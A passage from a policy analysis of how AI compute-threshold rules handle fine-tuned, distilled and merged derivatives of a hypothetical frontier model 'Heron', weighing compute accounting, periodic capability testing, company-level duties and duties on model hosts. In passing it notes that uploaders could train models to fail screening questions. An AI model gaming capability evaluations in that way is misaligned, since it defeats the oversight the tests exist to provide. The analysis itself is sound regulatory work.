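| Re-test at fixed intervals | Weekly updates, new tools | A crossing can go unnoticed for a whole interval |
| Attach duties to companies | Weekly updates, new tools, distilled model | Leaves out small modifiers and anonymous uploaders |
| Attach duties to hosts | Cheap fine-tune, chain and merge, if someone publishes them | Can't reach private copies |

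### Counting more compute

If the EU added up compute along a chain, the second company to modify Heron would become a provider, because it and the first company together added 39% of the original compute. The third company's status would depend on where the count starts. If the count restarts from the second company's model, the third company has added only 14% and isn't a provider, even if its version is the one that crosses the threshold. If the count always starts from Heron, the total reaches 59% and the third company becomes a provider too.

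Counting compute from the original model closes the gap better, but it could make a hobbyist who trains the final version for an afternoon responsible for the whole chain. The rule would therefore need a minimum contribution, as SB 1047 had for fine-tuning. It would also need records, so it could require anyone who publishes a modified model to name its parent and state the total compute so far. This would take little work if the parent's developer had done the same.

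The totals might not be comparable, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that any compute rule has to answer, such as whether to count repeated work when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and where training ends if a model keeps learning while people use it. If three companies in three jurisdictions answer these questions differently, adding up their figures doesn't tell us much. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated computation and discarded branches of development, because companies could otherwise leave out much of their work, but the European Commission lets providers exclude some of both.

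Adding up compute does nothing for the cheap fine-tune, which adds 0.03% however anyone counts it.

The obvious fix for distilled models is to add the teacher's compute to their own. Heron Mini's total would then rise from 6 × 10^24 to about 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make it a frontier model under California law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports counting the teacher's compute and cites the Commission, but the Commission's final guidelines exclude a parent model's training compute.

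This would cover Heron Mini, but also many harmless models. A student model with a hundredth of Heron Mini's parameters would have a total above 10^26 if it had learned from Heron, even if it could barely hold a conversation.

A student model can also fall below the systemic-risk threshold because its training data is public. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider needn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Suppose a student takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its private training data took 9 × 10^24 to generate. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just inside the systemic-risk class. If the data were public, the total would fall to 2 × 10^24, though the student would be the same. The Commission excludes this compute because people may be unable to tell synthetic data from the rest of the internet. A rule that counted teachers would face the same difficulty with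 anyone who trained on a public collection of Heron's answers.

A simpler rule would be to check whether a teacher model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, to require a quick test of any student model that a developer deliberately distilled from it. The original version of New York's RAISE Act was also based on the teacher's status instead of adding up compute.

### Testing behaviour and testing on a schedule

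The Joint Research Centre study proposes testing how much a model's behaviour has changed, which addresses the question more directly. If the developer tested Heron 1.1 with its command line, it could catch a crossing that involved no training. Comparing each weekly update with the last fully assessed version would account for gradual change. The test would have to measure dangerous abilities specifically.

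Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous properties decide whether the law applies, developers have a "perverse" incentive not to investigate them. The security firm, for example, gets no benefit from the money it spends if it tests its fine-tune and finds nothing. If it finds something, it may acquire all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. A better rule would require the quick test from everyone who sells a modified frontier model, so that a company couldn't avoid the duty by staying ignorant. It could also reduce the firm's duties after a bad result, for example by letting it pass the model to a government institute for the full assessment.

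Testing at fixed intervals avoids having to decide whether each update is significant enough to require an assessment. If tests were six months apart, a threshold crossing at a random time would go unnoticed for three months on average. Testing every three months would halve that delay but double the number of assessments.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a related complaint about SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which can be due even when nothing has changed. It warns that the summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analyse them and share what they learn. This is a fair worry about paperwork, but it applies less to repeated tests, which can produce new information about an unchanged model because testers' tools and prompts improve.

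Testing at fixed intervals could also help with open-weight models, where the existing rules do least. Every six months, Heron's developer could fine-tune the released weights with the best publicly available methods, give the resulting model current tools, and publish how close it came to each threshold. The developer couldn't recall the weights if the results were bad, but companies would have some warning before they had to defend themselves against the model. A fine-tune on the scale of the security firm's would take little compute, so most of the cost would probably be staff time.

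### Attaching duties to companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of particular models. In their sample wording, the rules would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between these regular disclosures, it might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

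The advantage is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. The thirtieth update, the command line, Heron Mini and a dangerous combination of two models would all fall under the same duty. The company would still have to judge which gains were "substantial", and measuring gains is harder than defining a new model.

A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example by looking at who controls a group of banks, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. Their argument seems right for a corporate group, but the three independent companies in the chain could each spend well under $1 billion without evading anything.

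Out of Control, a post criticising SB 53's revenue threshold, raises more general objections to thresholds based on company size. Such thresholds can discourage companies from growing past them and can favour large buyers who outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. A threshold based on AI spending would no longer accidentally cover banks and retailers, but the incentive to outsource would remain.

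Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a more serious problem that dangerous capabilities might spread to many models behind the frontier, and write that they don't have "any very good answer" to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Those investments would help no matter who had made the dangerous version, even if it was an anonymous uploader.

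California could adopt part of the idea without replacing SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a mixed design in which training one very large model brings all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. If SB 53 applied a large frontier developer's duties to all its foundation models, Heron Mini would be covered without a new compute formula. The developer would need permission to assess its weaker models as a group, or it would spend a lot of time on models that pose no threat.

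A company-level duty is still limited by the quality of the assessments it requires. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened their safety commitments or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them. A proposal in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. The organisation could specify when companies must re-test their models, and probably revise its rules faster than a legislature could. Critics expect it either to serve the industry or to stifle it. It would bind only frontier developers, so it wouldn't help with the anonymous merge.

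### Attaching duties to hosts

When an open-weight model is released anonymously, the website that distributes it is the only identifiable party handling it. Existing rules mostly do not cover these websites. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available for copying, which these websites do, but only frontier developers must report when they deploy.

A model host could require uploaders to verify their identity, name the parent models and state how much compute they added. This would document each chain of derivatives and identify who is responsible for a merged model. The host could also run a quick screen for dangerous capabilities and withhold any model that scored unusually high until someone had tested it more thoroughly.

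The screen would take little computation. Asking 50 questions of a model the size of Heron, with 2,000 tokens allowed for each answer, would take about 10^17 FLOP, or three to four minutes on one chip at the speed in the Commission's example. In practice, a model that large needs several chips and uses them less efficiently. A realistic hacking test would take far more computation, since the model may have to work for hours in a simulated network, so the host could run one only on the few models that the quick screen flagged.

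The other drawbacks are harder to estimate. Someone would have to write the questions and keep them secret, or uploaders could train their models to answer them wrongly. False alarms would delay legitimate research, and a host that feared fines might remove anything doubtful. A small non-profit archive might close. Identity checks would discourage some people with good reasons to publish anonymously.

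The European Commission allows "user verification processes" for open-source models as a reasonable safety measure, provided that they don't unfairly discriminate. A developer could therefore identify who downloads its weights without losing the EU's open-source exemptions, where they apply. But a verified user could still pass the weights to anyone else.

Duties on model-hosting sites would work best for people who want others to use their models. A hobbyist who publishes a merged model will probably use a popular site and accept its conditions. Someone who makes a dangerous version for their own use has no reason to upload it, and in that case the original developer's tests before release remain the only assessment anyone can carry out.
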